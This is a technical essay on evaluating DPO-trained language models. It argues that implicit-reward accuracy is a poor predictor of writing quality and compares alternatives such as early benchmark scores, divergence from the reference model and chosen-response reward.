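Chittepu and colleagues suggest that iterative sampling overfits to noisy weak preferences. But a model can't predict random labeling errors, so they can't explain an accuracy of 80% on test pairs. The model must have learned something systematic about how UltraFeedback's scores separate nearly equal answers. That could include quirks of GPT-4's ratings that have little to do with good writing. Training equally on all pairs isn't a sufficient explanation either, since plain DPO does the same.

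Iterative sampling still beat plain DPO on both writing measures, so higher accuracy did not come with worse writing in that comparison. The trade-off appears when the two sampling methods are compared with each other.

The correlation with true margins tracked win rate better than accuracy did across the six methods, but this advantage disappeared in a second experiment. Across the six methods, its rank correlation with UltraRM win rate was 0.60, compared with −0.14 for accuracy. The second experiment used 5,000 pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini judging which preferences were stronger. Multiplying the loss by the true margin gave both the highest accuracy (64.02%) and the highest rank correlation with true margins, but won only 50.7% of comparisons with plain DPO. Random sampling had an accuracy of 62.98% and won 62.2%.

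### Why accuracy and writing come apart

Accuracy gives every pair the same weight, however much the two responses differ in quality. If a test set has 60 weak pairs, whose responses differ by 1 point, and 40 strong pairs, whose responses differ by 4, each correctly ranked pair adds 1 percentage point to accuracy, whether it is weak or strong.

| | Weak pairs correct | Strong pairs correct | Accuracy | Share of quality difference ordered correctly |
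|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 48 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 76% | 73% |
| Policy B | 39 of 60 | 34 of 40 | 73% | 80% |

Policy A is more accurate, but policy B makes fewer of the mistakes that matter most. Accuracy also doesn't measure how large the policy's own margins are.

Accuracy depends only on whether the policy favors the chosen response, not on how good that response is. Pan and colleagues held the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses constant and found that DPO gave better results when the chosen responses were better in absolute terms. Two datasets could therefore be equally easy to classify and still produce models of different quality.

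A more basic problem is that the pairs don't determine where the rest of the probability goes, as in the earlier example with four responses. Rafailov and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a prompt has three possible responses. The data compare only the first two, and each is preferred once. If the reference model gives those two the same probability, every policy that also does so minimizes the DPO loss. One such policy splits its probability evenly between them, and another puts almost all of it on the third response, which nobody has rated.

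In a small recurrent network trained on a single preference between two sequences of actions, DPO, IPO and SLiC all tended to move a large share of the probability to sequences outside the data. Repeated DPO runs gave noticeably different results.

This explanation fits Tang and colleagues' online policies well. As those policies improved, they learned from their own new responses, so their probabilities for the old pairs changed largely as a side effect. It could also explain the weak relationship in the DPO runs on summaries, since a policy can keep classifying pairs correctly as its writing drifts.

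Implicit-reward accuracy measures change from the reference model, so a model that already wrote well before DPO may score lower than a poor model that changed a lot. This makes comparisons between models with different reference models unreliable. It can't explain the lack of a relationship between accuracy and win rate among runs of the same size in the Qwen3 and Pythia experiments, because those runs shared a reference model.

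Saturation doesn't explain those results either. Once training accuracy reaches 100%, as it did for Zephyr, it can't be used to compare checkpoints. But the Pythia experiment measured accuracy on held-out prompts, and the Qwen3 models trained for only one epoch, so their logged accuracies came from pairs they had not yet trained on.

### Where the logged accuracy helps

Held-out accuracy can show whether offline training has taught the model anything general about the labels. If accuracy is still near 50% after an epoch, the labels may be too noisy, the learning rate too low or the data badly formatted. Mahadik and colleagues' validation set has 1,300 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so an accuracy of 55% would be clearly better than chance.

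*AgenticGen* (2026) describes a system for generating video advertisements and uses preference labels based on how well ads performed commercially. After DPO, implicit-reward accuracy averaged 57.41%, which suggests that the model learned something from a noisy commercial signal. The paper compares this with 50.18% before DPO, but that figure is based on likelihoods because the starting model's implicit rewards are all zero. Since the two figures use different metrics, chance accuracy of 50% is a safer baseline.

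Swapped labels are one failure that doesn't show up in the training log. If a bug exchanges the chosen and rejected responses throughout the data, the model learns to favor the worse responses, and the logged accuracy rises as usual. Testing the model on a small set of pairs from another source, with obvious right answers, would expose the error.

Comparing training and held-out accuracy is also a simple test for memorization. If training accuracy is near 100% and held-out accuracy is 70%, the model has memorized individual labels. As with Zephyr, this memorization may not have harmed the model's writing.

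Accuracy is easier than loss to compare between runs with different betas. It also takes little compute and, unlike a win rate, is repeatable. *MixDPO* (2026) scores human-labeled pairs directly for that reason, though it uses the policy's log-probability margin rather than the implicit reward. Accuracy can still be imprecise on a small test set. With the 425 test examples used in that paper, its standard error would be about 2.4 points.

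Little evidence supports using accuracy to choose a checkpoint. The best evidence comes from the two smallest Qwen3 models, and even there accuracy may only have reflected the learning rate. The case for using held-out accuracy is stronger if the DPO model will serve as a judge.

### What to log instead

The best-supported alternative to logged accuracy is to score answers the model writes during training. For the three largest models in the Qwen3 experiment, benchmark scores after about 30% of training predicted the final ranking better than logged accuracy did. For the 4B model, the leader at that point was also the final winner. Mahadik and colleagues recommend using several chat benchmarks and checking the other tests for lost abilities. Evaluation took about 29% of their reported computing time, but that included two judges and many checkpoints.

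Early scores are better for narrowing the options than for making the final choice, since the correlation was only 0.63 for the 14B model. Developers should also keep intermediate checkpoints, because win rate can fall later in training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a Pythia 1B model trained with DPO reached a win rate of 52.3% during the run but finished at 49.2%. Comparing the final result with the highest of several noisy measurements exaggerates the drop, but a decline is consistent with the early peaks that Rafailov and colleagues found.

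Divergence from the reference model is another useful quantity. To estimate it, a developer samples answers from the policy and averages $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is the mean implicit reward of the model's own answers divided by beta. Tang and colleagues used one answer to each of 256 prompts. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates followed a curve that Gao and colleagues had proposed for reward models:

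$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the divergence, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. If both are positive, the curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The fitted curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but about the same error as a quadratic in $d$. A developer still needs some win rates to fit the constants, so using divergence can reduce the number of judged comparisons but not eliminate the need for them.

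The evidence conflicts on whether the mean implicit reward of chosen responses indicates a good model. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations for a customer-service agent. One run's score on banking tasks fell to 0.01, and another run lost much of its ability on airline and retail tasks. A positive chosen reward was a better sign of a good checkpoint than the margin or the accuracy. In the summarization runs, however, win rates first rose as the chosen reward became more negative, and fell only later.

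The tasks may explain the difference. A tool-calling agent often has only a few correct sequences of actions, so making one less likely can directly cause failures. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so a model can give less probability to the one in the data and still write others that are just as good. A negative chosen reward is therefore a reason to inspect the model's output, especially on tasks with few right answers, but not a reason to discard the checkpoint.

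Developers who already log held-out accuracy could report it separately for weak and strong preferences when their data include ratings. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, the most accurate model had become less accurate on the strong pairs, which the overall figure of 80% did not show. Nobody seems to have tested whether choosing checkpoints by accuracy on strong pairs alone would yield better ones.
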